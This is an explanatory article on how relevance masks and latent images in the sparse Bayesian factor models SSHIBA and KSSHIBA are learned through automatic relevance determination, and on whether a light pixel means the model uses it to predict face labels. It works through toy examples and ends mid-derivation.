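# What learned pixel masks and latent images reveal about what a sparse model relies on

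## What are relevance masks and latent images?

A relevance mask is a picture with one learned relevance value per pixel, and the same mask applies to every image given to the model. A latent image shows which pixels one hidden factor in the model brightens and which it darkens. Both come from sparse factor models, which are statistical models that explain many measurements by a few unobserved numbers. They are called sparse because they hold many of their weights at or near zero.

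The running example is a pair of such models from 2020, both built at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and trained on photographs of faces. In January, *Sparse Semi-supervised Heterogeneous Interbattery Bayesian Analysis* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Gómez-Verdejo and Olmos, 2020) introduced SSHIBA, whose name abbreviates the title. A journal version (Sevilla, Gómez and Olmos, 2021) followed in *Pattern Recognition* in December 2021. In June 2020, *Bayesian Sparse Factor Analysis with Kernelized Observations* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Guerrero-López and colleagues, 2020) added KSSHIBA, which works on similarities between photographs instead of on pixels. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, but they are useful here because a reader can follow the arithmetic by hand.

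People tend to read the pictures as they would a photograph. In the SSHIBA paper, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues do this with a mask learned for telling seven people apart, concluding that the algorithm focuses on areas such as the forehead. Whether a mask can support that conclusion depends on where its values come from and what "focuses on" means.

### From photographs to numbers

A greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values. Writing out a 60-by-40 grid row by row gives a list of 2,400 numbers, and statisticians call each position in the list a feature. The list doesn't record which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the positions in the same way in every photograph would leave SSHIBA with exactly the same learning problem. If a mask looks like a face when it is folded back into the grid, the face therefore comes from regularities in the photographs rather than from anything built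 into the model.

The labels become numbers too. A "view" is one kind of data about an example. In the simplest case, each photograph has two views, its pixels and its labels.

### The linear factor model

SSHIBA assumes that a short list of unobserved numbers, the latent factors, generates every view of a photograph. Call that list z, the pixels x and the label scores y. Then

pixels: x = Wz + b + noise

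labels: y = Vz + c + noise

The same z appears in both lines, and this is how the model ties pixels to labels. The entries of W and V are loadings, each of which links one latent factor to one pixel or one label. The constants b and c set the average level of each pixel and each score. (The SSHIBA paper numbers its views and writes W with a superscript 1 or 2 where this notation has W and V.)

When the label is a person's name, the model picks the name with the highest score in y. For yes-or-no attributes, it uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), to turn each score s into a probability between 0 and 1.

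A toy image of two by two pixels shows how the pieces fit. Suppose the model has two latent factors and one label, "wears glasses", with these loadings:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-left pixel | 2 | 0 |
| Top-right pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom-left pixel | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom-right pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Label: glasses | 1.5 | 0 |

The first four lines of numbers are W and the last is V. Suppose every pixel has an average level of 5 and c is −1. Before noise, a photograph with z = (1, −1) has a top-left pixel of 5 + 2 = 7, a top-right pixel of 6, a bottom-left pixel of 5 − 3 = 2 and a bottom-right pixel of 5. Its score for glasses is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.62.

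Each row of W corresponds to a pixel and each column to a latent factor. A column has one entry per pixel, so it can be reshaped into an image, called a latent image. Column 1's latent image has a bright top-left corner, a dimmer top-right corner and nothing below. Column 2's has a single lit pixel at the bottom left. In SSHIBA, the columns have 2,400 entries and the latent images look like blurred faces, which the model adds in different proportions to reconstruct each photograph.

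The arithmetic so far has gone from factors to pixels. Prediction has to go from pixels to factors, since a new photograph comes without its factors or its label. To estimate the factors, the model needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes a quantity before any data come in. SSHIBA's prior for each latent factor is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Combining the prior with the observed pixels gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. If the noise in every toy pixel also has variance 1, the posterior mean of factor 1 is (2×2 + 1×1)/(1 + 2² + 1²) = 5/6, and that of factor 2 is (3×(−3))/(1 + 3²) = −0.9. The prior pulls both estimates a little closer to zero than the true values of 1 and −1. The model then multiplies the estimates by the label's loadings to get a score of 1.5 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.25.

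The loadings also have priors, and the relevance mask comes from these. Each loading has a normal prior centred on zero with some precision, which is the inverse of the variance. A loading of 2 is plausible when the precision is 1, but very unlikely when it is 10,000, because the standard deviation is then only 0.01. SSHIBA gives each pixel its own precision, γ, which applies to the pixel's entire row of W. It learns γ from the training data through automatic relevance determination (ARD), which shrinks groups of weights that the data do not support. A pixel with a high γ has loadings near zero and appears dark in the mask, while a pixel with a low γ appears light. In the toy model, other things being equal, the bottom-right pixel would be darkest and the bottom-left pixel lightest.

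KSSHIBA obtains its mask differently. Its pixel view lists the similarities between one photograph and each of the training photographs, computed by a function called a kernel. To compare two photographs, the kernel squares the difference at each pixel, multiplies the square by that pixel's relevance λ, adds up the results and takes e to the power of minus the sum. A pixel with λ = 0 has no effect on any similarity. A high λ means a pixel is relevant, whereas a high γ means it is irrelevant, but both papers print relevant pixels in lighter shades. The loadings of this view link factors to training photographs rather than to pixels, so a column of them can't be reshaped into an image of a face. The latent images discussed here therefore all come from SSHIBA, although KSSHIBA also has relevance masks.

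### The face photographs

Most of the pictures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a research collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, gathered from the web (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007). Each image is 250 by 250 pixels. The SSHIBA experiments use a version with the faces already aligned by software. Without alignment, a shared mask would make little sense, because pixel 700 could be an eye in one photograph and a collar in the next. The SSHIBA researchers cropped the images, reduced them to 60 by 40 pixels and set two tasks.

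In the first task, called LFW, the model names the person in a photograph. The task uses only the seven people with the most photographs, 1,277 images in all. In the second, LFWA, the model predicts 73 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, such as gender, hair colour and glasses. KSSHIBA repeats the naming task on LFW and adds three smaller collections.

| Dataset | Model | Photographs | Pixels | Labels |
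| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFW | SSHIBA, KSSHIBA | 1,277 | 2,400 | 7 people |
| LFWA | SSHIBA | 22,343 | 2,400 | 73 attributes |
| warpAR10P | KSSHIBA | 130 | 2,400 | 10 people |
| Yale | KSSHIBA | 165 | 1,024 | 15 people |
| Olivetti | KSSHIBA | 400 | 1,024 | 40 people |

The 22,343 photographs listed for LFWA are about 9,000 more than all of LFW contains, and Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

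Three features of the data affect how the masks should be read. First, classifiers produced the 73 attribute values for each photograph. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page describes the values as computed, and Columbia University, whose researchers produced them, explains on the page of a sister dataset that they come from classifiers. A model trained on LFWA thus learns to reproduce the output of other programs, including their errors. Second, the Columbia page warns that LFW often has several photographs of a person from one event, in similar clothes and the same surroundings, and that algorithms can exploit this. Cropping removes some of those surroundings, but perhaps not all. Third, the collection is unbalanced, with very few children, no babies, relatively few women, and more photographs of George W. Bush than of anyone else, so a mask shared by all images is specific to this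 group of people.

### A shared mask and a per-image mask

The heat maps that readers may have seen laid over photographs are probably different from relevance masks and latent images. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes methods that take one image and one output of a network and return a relevance score for each pixel. The simplest method computes how fast the score for a label such as "greyhound" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The map can be quite different for another photograph or another label.

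SSHIBA learns a single mask for the whole dataset, with one γ per pixel. The mask is the same for every photograph and for all seven people or all 73 attributes. It therefore cannot show, for instance, that the model used the hairline to recognise the person in a particular photograph, or that the pixels around the eyes matter for "glasses" but not for "hair colour".

### Four senses of "relies on"

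The claim that a model relies on a pixel has at least four senses, and in ordinary cases it can be true in one sense and false in another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, with a different definition for each kind of relevance. They argue that importance methods should be swapped or benchmarked against each other only if they target the same kind. Three of their definitions correspond to three of the senses below.

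*Representation* means that the model reconstructs the pixel. A model can represent a pixel without using it to predict the label. In the toy model, the bottom-left pixel has the largest loading, but its factor has no weight on the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, between information that is merely present inside a network and information that its later computations use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, the count can be read from the internal vectors that stand for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors flips the answer, although little about the count can be read from them.

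A model *uses* a pixel if changing that pixel can change the prediction. In the toy model, the score for glasses uses only the top two pixels. Raskutti and colleagues define the term formally by saying that a model f does not use a feature if some function of the other features alone gives the same output as f for every possible input. They also define a local version, for inputs close to a given example.

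The weight of the cook's bowl is unrelated to how much flour is in it. Statisticians call such a quantity a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the target and helps only by cancelling noise in another measurement, here the reading on the scale. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that the best possible model may rely on suppressors, and that several popular methods assign them importance. That result is correct if the question is whether the model uses a feature, but it misleads anyone who assumes that an important feature is associated with the label.

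That association is the third sense, *information*. Wet umbrellas by an office door are informative about rain, even for a weather service that never looks at them. Formally, a pixel has no information about a label if the two are statistically independent. This definition applies to a pixel taken alone. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) shows that a feature can be associated with the target on its own but not once the other features are known, like a second thermometer on the same wall. The reverse can also happen, as with the cook's bowl.

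The last term is *need*, which means that accuracy falls without the pixel even after retraining. A commuter checks the clock on her platform every morning. If the railway removes it, she looks at the one across the tracks and still catches her train, so she used the first clock without needing it. Raskutti and colleagues define need as the difference between the lowest error that any model of a given class can reach without the feature and the lowest it can reach with it. Retraining is essential because, as *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues, methods that alter a feature's values without retraining the model will find a loss for any feature the model happens to use, including features that the best model could do without. For the same reason, *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for computing importance scores, comes with the caution that such scores measure reliance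 under one particular intervention, such as shuffling a feature or refitting without it, rather than statistical dependence in general.

A model can also need some pixels more than others. With both top pixels available, the variance of the toy model's estimate of factor 1 is 1/6. It rises to 1/5 without the top-right pixel and to 1/2 without the top-left pixel. If the noise were negligible, either pixel alone would determine the factor almost exactly. The model would still use both pixels, but it wouldn't need either one as long as it had the other.

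## How does the model learn a relevance for every pixel?

SSHIBA and KSSHIBA learn their masks by automatic relevance determination (ARD), which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the early 1990s to find out which inputs help a neural network predict an output. SSHIBA applies ARD to weights that run from latent factors to pixels, rather than from inputs towards an output, so "relevance" has a different meaning.

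### ARD before face photographs

*Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's winning entry in a 1992–93 competition run by an American engineering society. The task was to predict a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water from the weather. The weather can enter a network in many forms, such as the current humidity or its average over three days, and MacKay didn't know which would help. Including useless forms makes an ordinary network's predictions worse, because in a finite dataset a useless input correlates slightly with the output by chance, so the network gives it small weights.

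MacKay's remedy was to give each input its own precision and to learn the precisions along with the weights. This switches useless inputs off because of the shape of the normal distribution. Every normal density has a total area of 1, so a narrow one centred on zero is tall near zero and almost zero elsewhere. A weight of 0.1 has a density of 0.40 under a precision of 1 and 2.42 under a precision of 100. If all of an input's weights are about that small, the higher precision fits them better. A weight of 2 has a density of 0.05 under the lower precision and practically none under the higher one. Inputs with small weights therefore get high precisions, which shrink the weights further, while inputs with large weights keep low precisions. At the optimum, the prior variance equals the average square of the weights it governs, counting only the weights that the data determine well.

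The relevances MacKay's networks learned were plausible. For predicting heating water, the time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs. The 72-hour average humidity was also relevant, but the current humidity was not. The evidence that ARD improved the predictions is mixed. When MacKay continued training the networks without separate precisions, their error on held-back data rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data the gap was smaller, and the networks without ARD did slightly better for heating water.

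Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, also found the Bayesian approach effective for determining which inputs are relevant. Neal drew random samples from the posterior, whereas MacKay had searched for the single best set of precisions. The thesis also showed that, under suitable priors, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its size approaches infinity. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, traces how ARD passed through this result into kernel methods. KSSHIBA's pixel weights come from the kernel version of ARD, and SSHIBA's precisions come from the original version.

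MacKay warned that maximising over many precisions at once can give an answer that is unrepresentative of the whole distribution. He accepted the risk for 28 precisions because he expected the relevances of his inputs to be roughly independent. SSHIBA has 2,400 pixel precisions, and neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together. Keeping a distribution for each precision instead of a single best value helps, but SSHIBA treats these distributions as independent, so part of the concern remains.

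### Two precisions for every loading

SSHIBA extends an earlier factor model, Bayesian inter-battery factor analysis (BIBFA), which Aalto University's *CCAGFA*, a package for the statistics language R, implements. In BIBFA, each latent factor has a precision α in each view. If the pixels don't need a factor, its α for the pixel view becomes high and shrinks all of its pixel loadings. SSHIBA keeps α and adds γ, the precision that belongs to a pixel. The prior on the loading that links pixel d to factor k is

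w_dk ~ Normal(0, 1/(γ_d α_k))

With γ = 0.5 and α = 2, the prior variance is 1. Multiplying either precision by 100 reduces it to 0.01. A loading can therefore be large only if neither its pixel nor its factor has a high precision. (In the SSHIBA paper, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues call α the row-wise prior and γ the column-wise one. In their layout, however, γ_d covers row d of the loadings and α_k covers column k.)

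The prior on each loading depends on γ_d and α_k only through their product, so doubling every γ and halving every α leaves it unchanged. The loadings therefore don't determine the overall scale of γ. The gamma priors on γ and α do, but only weakly if they are vague. A pixel's brightness is therefore relative to the other pixels in the same mask, and a γ of 3 can indicate different relevance in different trained models.

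### Fitting the model in turns

The unknowns include the latent factors of every photograph, 2,400 rows of pixel loadings and all the precisions. Their exact joint posterior involves an integral that has no workable solution. SSHIBA approximates the posterior by a product of simpler distributions, one for each group of unknowns, and adjusts them to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. This approach is called variational inference. If all the groups but one stay fixed, there is a formula for the best distribution of the remaining one, so the algorithm can go round them in turn:

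1. For each photograph, it estimates the latent factors z from the pixels and the labels together, given the current loadings.
2. For each pixel, it estimates the loadings by regressing the pixel's brightness on z. This is a ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on squared weights, and the penalty on w_dk is proportional to γ_d α_k.
3. For each factor, it updates α_k from the sizes of the loadings in column k.
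4. For each pixel, it updates γ_d from the sizes of the loadings in row d.
5. It updates the average levels, the noise precision and the label scores. In the naming task, this last update keeps the score of the right person above the other six.

The labels have their own loadings and precisions, which the algorithm updates in the same way.

During training, the algorithm deletes a latent factor once all of its loadings in every view fall below 10⁻⁶, but it has no such rule for pixels. Training ends when a round improves the bound by less than about one part in 10⁸, or after 50,000 rounds.

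The result can depend on the starting point, because the bound may have several peaks. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues trained the model from ten initialisations and kept the run with the best bound. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how similar the ten masks were. Cai explains that ARD can produce different patterns of relevance from different starting points, and recommends checking how much the objective varies across restarts. If two runs had almost equal bounds but different masks, the choice between the masks would be close to arbitrary.

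### What the mask displays

Step 4 produces the mask, and its formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let the gamma prior on γ_d have shape a₀ and rate b₀. Its log density is (a₀ − 1) ln γ_d − b₀γ_d, plus a constant. Each of the K loadings in the pixel's row contributes ½ ln γ_d − ½ γ_d α_k w_dk², which comes from the log of the normal density. Together they give

(a₀ + K/2 − 1) ln γ_d − (b₀ + ½ Σ_k α_k w_dk²) γ_d

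This is the log density of another gamma distribution, with shape a₀ + K/2 and rate b₀ + ½ Σ_k α_k w_dk². Because the loadings are uncertain, the algorithm uses the expected square E[w_dk²] in place of w_dk², and the current mean of α_k. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate. Taking the reciprocal, and writing γ_d for the mean, gives

1/γ_d = (2b₀ + Σ_k α_k E[w_dk²]) / (K + 2a₀)

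Large loadings make γ_d small, so a high γ_d means that a pixel has low relevance. Because the constants a₀, b₀ and K are the same for every pixel, the mask ranks pixels by the sum Σ_k α_k E[w_dk²], in which each squared loading is weighted by the precision of its factor.

The toy model with four pixels and two factors is small enough to work through one update of γ by hand. Suppose both α are 1, every loading has a posterior variance of 0.1, and a₀ = b₀ = 0, the limit in which the gamma prior carries no information. The expected square of a loading is its squared mean plus its variance, so the top-left pixel, with mean loadings of 2 and 0, has expected squares of 4.1 and 0.1. Its 1/γ is (4.1 + 0.1)/2 = 2.1, so its γ is about 0.48.

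| Pixel | Mean loadings | 1/γ, first update | γ, first update | 1/γ, second update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-left | 2, 0 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Top-right | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Bottom-left | 0, 3 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 5.74 |
| Bottom-right | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 |

The algorithm updates α between the two updates of γ, using the same formula with the roles of pixels and factors exchanged. With four pixels, α_k is 4 divided by Σ_d γ_d E[w_dk²], which is 0.83 for factor 1 and 1.25 for factor 2. The second update of γ uses these values. Factor 2 has only one large loading, so its precision rises, and the pixel with that loading becomes even lighter. The table holds the loadings fixed, but a real run would also re-estimate them between the updates of γ.

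Because the sum is weighted by α, a pixel's brightness can differ from the variance that the factors explain in it. Each latent factor has a variance of 1, so the factors account for a variance of Σ_k w_dk² in pixel d. Suppose α is 0.5 for one factor and 4 for another. A pixel with loadings of 2 and 0 gets a variance of 4 from the factors, but its weighted sum is only 2. A pixel with loadings of 0 and 1 gets a variance of 1, but its weighted sum is 4. The second pixel would be lighter in the mask.

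Repeating the updates shows how ARD separates signal from chance. Take a single factor with α = 1, and suppose that its values for N photographs are known and have an average square of 1. Let τ be the noise precision. Ordinary least squares would estimate a pixel's loading as some number ŵ, with a sampling variance of 1/(τN). If steps 2 and 4 alternate until nothing changes, still with a₀ = b₀ = 0, the result is

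1/γ = ŵ² − 1/(τN) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

The model thus sets 1/γ to the squared loading estimate minus the amount that noise alone would produce on average. With τ = 1 and N = 100, that amount is 0.01. An estimate of 0.3 gives 1/γ = 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The loading then has a posterior mean of 0.267 and a variance of 0.009, and 0.267² + 0.009 ≈ 0.08, which matches 1/γ. If the estimate is 0.08, its square is 0.0064, which is less than 0.01, so γ grows without limit and the loading shrinks to zero.

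In this simple case, the threshold that a loading must exceed falls as the number of photographs grows. LFWA has about 17 times as many photographs as the naming task, so with the same noise its threshold would be about 17 times lower, and very weak regularities could keep a pixel from going dark.

A pixel's learned relevance also depends on its contrast. SSHIBA estimates each pixel's average level, but it uses one noise precision for the whole pixel view and does not equalise the pixels' spreads. Doubling one pixel's brightness range would double its estimated loading and quadruple its squared loading. Cai advises standardising the inputs before using ARD in Gaussian processes, since otherwise the learned values mix relevance with scale. A larger scale makes an input look less relevant in that setting, whereas it makes a pixel look more relevant in SSHIBA.

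When b₀ is above zero, 1/γ can't fall below 2b₀/(K + 2a₀), so SSHIBA never removes a pixel completely. It produces a ranking of the pixels, and someone has to choose the cutoff. Cai calls this effective sparsity. Other forms of ARD can set a relevance to exactly zero. For example, *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (Liu, Saha and Liang, 2024) gives each group of regression coefficients a prior variance and estimates it directly. If the estimate is zero, the group drops out of the model.

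### How labels reach the mask

The α and the squared loadings in the formula for 1/γ_d belong to the pixel view, and no label loading appears in it. The model would still produce a mask without any labels in the training data. This was impossible in MacKay's networks, because the weights that ARD controlled lay on the path from the inputs to the prediction, and the precisions depended on how well that prediction worked.

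Labels can affect the mask only through the latent factors. If the names in the training data move the z values of two people's photographs further apart, the regression in step 2 gives larger loadings to the pixels where the two people differ, and step 4 makes those pixels lighter.

The strength of this effect depends on how much the labels contribute to the estimate of z. In step 1, a factor's precision is 1 from its prior plus, for each view, the noise precision times the sum of the factor's expected squared loadings. If the noise precision is 1 in both views, loadings of 0.1 on all 2,400 pixels add 24, while loadings of 1 on all seven names add only 7, even though each is ten times larger. The balance could differ in a trained model, since SSHIBA learns the loadings and the noise of the pixel view. But nothing in the model ensures that the labels contribute enough for the mask to show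 which pixels matter for the task.

*Interpretable Generative and Discriminative Learning for Multimodal and Incomplete Clinical Data* (2025) presents a more recent model that combines a generative formulation, which captures relationships between views, with a discriminative one, which identifies what is relevant to the task. SSHIBA has only the generative formulation, so conclusions about the naming task drawn from its face masks need evidence from outside the mask formula.

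### KSSHIBA's weights inside a similarity

With λ_d as the relevance of pixel d, KSSHIBA's kernel gives photographs n and u a similarity of

k_nu = exp(−Σ_d λ_d (x_nd − x_ud)²)

This is the ARD kernel from the Gaussian-process literature in different notation. Cai gives each input a lengthscale ℓ, the distance over which the function changes appreciably, which is related to λ by λ = 1/(2ℓ²). In Cai's demonstration, 120 observations depend on only the first of two inputs. The fitted lengthscales are about 1.7 and 140, which correspond to λ values of roughly 0.17 and 0.000026.

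Training in that demonstration maximises the probability of the observed outputs. The logarithm of this probability has one term that rewards fit and another that penalises flexibility. A short lengthscale on a useless input adds flexibility without improving the fit, so training favours a long one. If every lengthscale became very long, the function would be nearly constant and would no longer fit the outputs. Because the outputs are fixed data, the model can fit them only by keeping the relevant inputs.

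KSSHIBA uses the kernel for something else. It arranges the similarities of all pairs of photographs in a matrix and treats this matrix as a view, in place of the pixels. The latent factors have to reconstruct it:

k_nu = Σ_k z_nk a_uk + noise

Here a_uk is the loading that links factor k to training photograph u. The mask displays λ. The model can also give each training photograph a precision, γ, which ranks the photographs and does not affect the mask.

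To learn λ, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues alternate between variational updates of the factors and loadings, as in SSHIBA, and gradient steps on λ with Adam, a standard optimiser. The gradient steps maximise the only part of the lower bound that depends on λ. Let r_nu be the current reconstruction of k_nu, computed from the mean factors and loadings. Completing the square in their expression gives

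objective(λ) = −(τ/2) Σ_n Σ_u (k_nu − r_nu)² + constant

In other words, a gradient step changes the pixel weights so that the kernel comes closer to its own reconstruction. The slope with respect to one weight is

τ Σ_n Σ_u (k_nu − r_nu) k_nu (x_nd − x_ud)²

A pixel gains weight if the pairs of photographs whose similarity exceeds the model's reconstruction of it tend to differ at that pixel, because more weight there lowers their similarity. A pixel with the same value in every photograph has a slope of zero, so its λ stays at its starting value. SSHIBA would shrink the loadings of such a pixel and turn it dark.

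As in SSHIBA, the labels can influence the mask only through the shared latent factors. If the labels bring photographs of the same person closer together in z, the reconstruction may assign those pairs higher similarities, and λ then adjusts to fit those similarities.

### Can the kernel mask collapse?

In KSSHIBA's objective, changing λ changes the matrix that the model has to reconstruct, so training can improve the reconstruction by making the matrix easier to fit. ARD in Gaussian processes does not have this weakness.

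If every pixel weight λ is zero, the exponent is zero for every pair of photographs, so every similarity equals 1. One latent factor reproduces this similarity matrix exactly, with z = 1 and a loading of 1 for every photograph. The squared error is then zero, the lowest possible value.

Two photographs that differ by 1 at a single pixel illustrate the slope towards this solution. Their similarity to each other is κ = e^−λ, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. The best one-factor reconstruction leaves a squared error of (1 − κ)².

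| λ | Similarity κ | Smallest squared error with one factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A second factor would remove the error at any λ, but the bound penalizes extra factors and loadings, so the constant matrix still has the smallest penalty. The constant matrix also raises the bound through the noise precision τ. As the error shrinks, τ grows, and the bound rises with the logarithm of τ for every entry of the matrix. The matrix has about 1.6 million entries for the 1,277 photographs of the naming task.

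The equations as Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues state them therefore have a degenerate optimum at or very near the all-zero mask. The priors on the factors and loadings pull the reconstruction slightly below 1, so the exact peak can lie just above λ = 0, where the kernel is still almost constant and almost useless for recognising anyone.

The labels do little to prevent this collapse. The model has to fit only one name per photograph but 1.6 million similarities, and it can explain the training names with latent factors that the kernel view doesn't use. The collapse would affect predictions only for a new photograph, whose similarities would all be close to 1 and wouldn't help identify the person. A test accuracy well above chance would therefore be evidence against a collapse, but the KSSHIBA paper shows its four face masks without reporting a test accuracy for them.

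Training can still stop far from the degenerate solution. The gradient steps hold the factors fixed, so they only move the kernel towards its current reconstruction. If that reconstruction is already close, as in an example that Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues show, the gradient is very small and λ barely changes. The stopping rule can also end a run before λ has drifted far, because training stops after 10,000 rounds, or earlier if the bound exceeds its average over roughly the last hundred rounds by less than about one part in 10,000. The mask's pattern then depends partly on the initial weights and on when training ended.

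Restarts offer no protection. KSSHIBA also keeps the best of ten runs by the lower bound, and a run that had collapsed would tend to have an excellent bound. Centring the kernel, which means subtracting its row and column averages, makes matters worse, since a constant matrix becomes a matrix of zeros and needs no factor at all. (The paper mentions centred kernels for some of its regression experiments.)

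An explicit restriction on λ could help, but Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues state no prior, penalty or constraint. Fixing the sum of the weights would not be enough, because the model could put all the weight on a pixel that hardly varies, and the kernel would again be nearly constant. It would be safer to fix the spread of the similarities, or to choose λ by how well the model predicts held-out labels.

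The published masks contain recognisable faces, so the weights behind them are not all equal, but the kernel could still have partially collapsed towards a constant. If each picture is scaled from its smallest value to its largest, dividing every λ by 1,000 leaves the picture unchanged but brings the kernel much closer to a constant. The similarities between different photographs would show whether this has happened. If nearly all of them lie between 0.99 and 1, the kernel hardly distinguishes one face from another, even though the mask still ranks the pixels.

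## Does a bright pixel mean that the model uses it to predict the label?

Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues read SSHIBA's two face masks as evidence of what each task requires. The mask for naming seven people is light on the forehead, and they conclude that the algorithm focuses on such areas to tell the seven apart. The mask for the 73 attributes is light in "completely different regions", which they attribute to the model now having to determine characteristics such as eye colour, race or the strength of the nose lines.

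Spelled out, the inference from a light forehead to a forehead used for naming has four steps:

1. A light pixel has large loadings on the latent factors.
2. Those factors affect the scores of the seven names.
3. A pixel with a large loading on such a factor therefore changes the scores when its brightness changes.
4. The two masks differ because the tasks differ.

The first step follows from the mask formula if "large" means large relative to the other pixels, after weighting by the factor precisions α. Any of the other three steps can fail.

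### Two tasks, two sets of photographs

The comparison between the masks is weak evidence about the tasks, because the training photographs differed as well as the labels. The naming model was trained on photographs of only seven people, and the attribute model on a much larger and more varied collection. SSHIBA estimates its pixel loadings from how brightness varies across the training photographs, so a different collection can produce a different mask even if the labels have no influence. For example, if the seven people differed mostly at the hairline, the upper forehead could be light in the mask of a model trained without any names.

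A fairer comparison would train the model on the same photographs three times, once with names, once with attributes and once with no labels. Any difference between the masks beyond what restarts produce would then be due to the labels. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues could have made a similar comparison, because another of their experiments combines names and attributes in a single model, but they show no mask from it.

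### From pixels to a label score

SSHIBA's equations give the effect of each pixel on each label exactly, so nobody has to guess it from the mask. A prediction has two stages. The model first estimates the latent factors from the pixels. With the loadings fixed, the posterior mean of the factors is

ẑ = (I + τWᵀW)⁻¹ τWᵀ(x − b)

Here τ is the noise precision of the pixels, I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. For each factor, the product Wᵀ(x − b) multiplies each pixel's deviation from its average level by the pixel's loading on that factor and sums the results. The inverse matrix corrects these sums for overlap between the factors and shrinks them towards the prior mean of zero.

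In the second stage, the model multiplies the estimated factors by the label loadings V and adds the constant c. Substituting ẑ gives

ŷ = c + B(x − b), with B = V(I + τWᵀW)⁻¹ τWᵀ

B contains the prediction coefficients, with one row per label and one column per pixel. Raising a pixel by one unit changes a label's score by the corresponding entry, so a non-zero entry means that the model uses the pixel for that score. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues allow predictions to use either single values for the loadings or an average over samples from the loadings' posterior. Averaging replaces B with the mean of several such matrices, so the score is still linear in the pixels.

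A pixel's coefficient measures its effect on a score, which the model then converts into a label. For a yes-or-no attribute with probability p, the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A pixel with a coefficient of 0.8 can therefore change the probability by at most 0.2 per unit of brightness, and by much less when p is close to 0 or 1. For names, the model picks the one with the highest of seven scores, so only differences between the rows of B affect the choice. A pixel that adds 0.5 to all seven scores has seven non-zero coefficients but can never change the predicted name.

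Each row of B can be reshaped into a 60-by-40 picture, which gives 73 pictures for the attributes and one for every pair of people in the naming task. The single mask can't replace them all. It also omits the label loadings V, which B includes, and B depends on α and γ only through the fitted loadings.

### A light pixel with no effect on the score

An example with three pixels is enough to show that the two quantities differ. Suppose the noise in each pixel has variance 0.25, so τ = 4, and the label score is z₁.

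| Pixel | How the model generates it | Sum of squared loadings | Prediction coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | z₁ + noise | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3z₂ + noise | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | noise | 0 | 0 |

No pixel loads on both factors, so I + τWᵀW is diagonal, with entries 1 + 4×1 = 5 and 1 + 4×9 = 37. The estimate of z₁ is 4/5 of pixel 1, and the estimate of z₂ is 12/37 of pixel 2. The label loads 1 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, so the pixel coefficients for predicting it are 0.8, 0 and 0. With equal factor precisions, the mask would still show pixel 2 as by far the lightest. The model reconstructs pixel 2 well but does not use it to predict the label.

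Unequal precisions change how light pixel 2 is but do not make it dark. If every γ starts at 1 and we ignore the posterior variances and the constants of the gamma priors, the update for α gives 3/1 = 3 for factor 1 and 3/9 = 1/3 for factor 2. The weighted sums in the mask are then 3×1 = 3 for pixel 1, (1/3)×9 = 3 for pixel 2 and 0 for pixel 3. Pixel 2 is no longer lighter than pixel 1, the only pixel that affects the label, but it is just as light. It would be as dark as pixel 3 only if α for its factor were zero, and no update produces that value.

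Factors like z₂ are normal in this model, because the separate precisions for each view let a factor explain variation in the pixels alone. Photographs vary for many reasons that have little to do with identity, such as lighting direction or head angle. A factor for light from the left could have large loadings on half the face and loadings near zero on the names.

A pixel that shares a factor with the label may still have no effect on the prediction. Let pixel 1 be z₁ + z₂ + noise and pixel 2 be 0.8z₁ + z₂ + noise, with the same noise variance and the same label as before. The sums of squared loadings are 2 and 1.64, so with equal factor precisions both pixels are light. The prediction coefficients are 0.44 and 0. Pixel 2 varies with the label, but it adds no information about z₁ once the model has pixel 1. An exact zero requires exactly these loadings, but we should expect small coefficients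 on light pixels wherever pixels carry overlapping information. If 100 pixels each equal z₁ plus separate noise, each has a squared loading of 1 and a coefficient of about 0.01.

In KSSHIBA, the mask is closer to use. The score there is linear in the similarities k_u between a new photograph and each training photograph u. Its coefficients, β_u, come from the same formula, with the similarity loadings in place of W. Differentiating the kernel gives the effect on the score of a small change in pixel d:

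−2λ_d Σ_u β_u k_u (x_d − x_ud)

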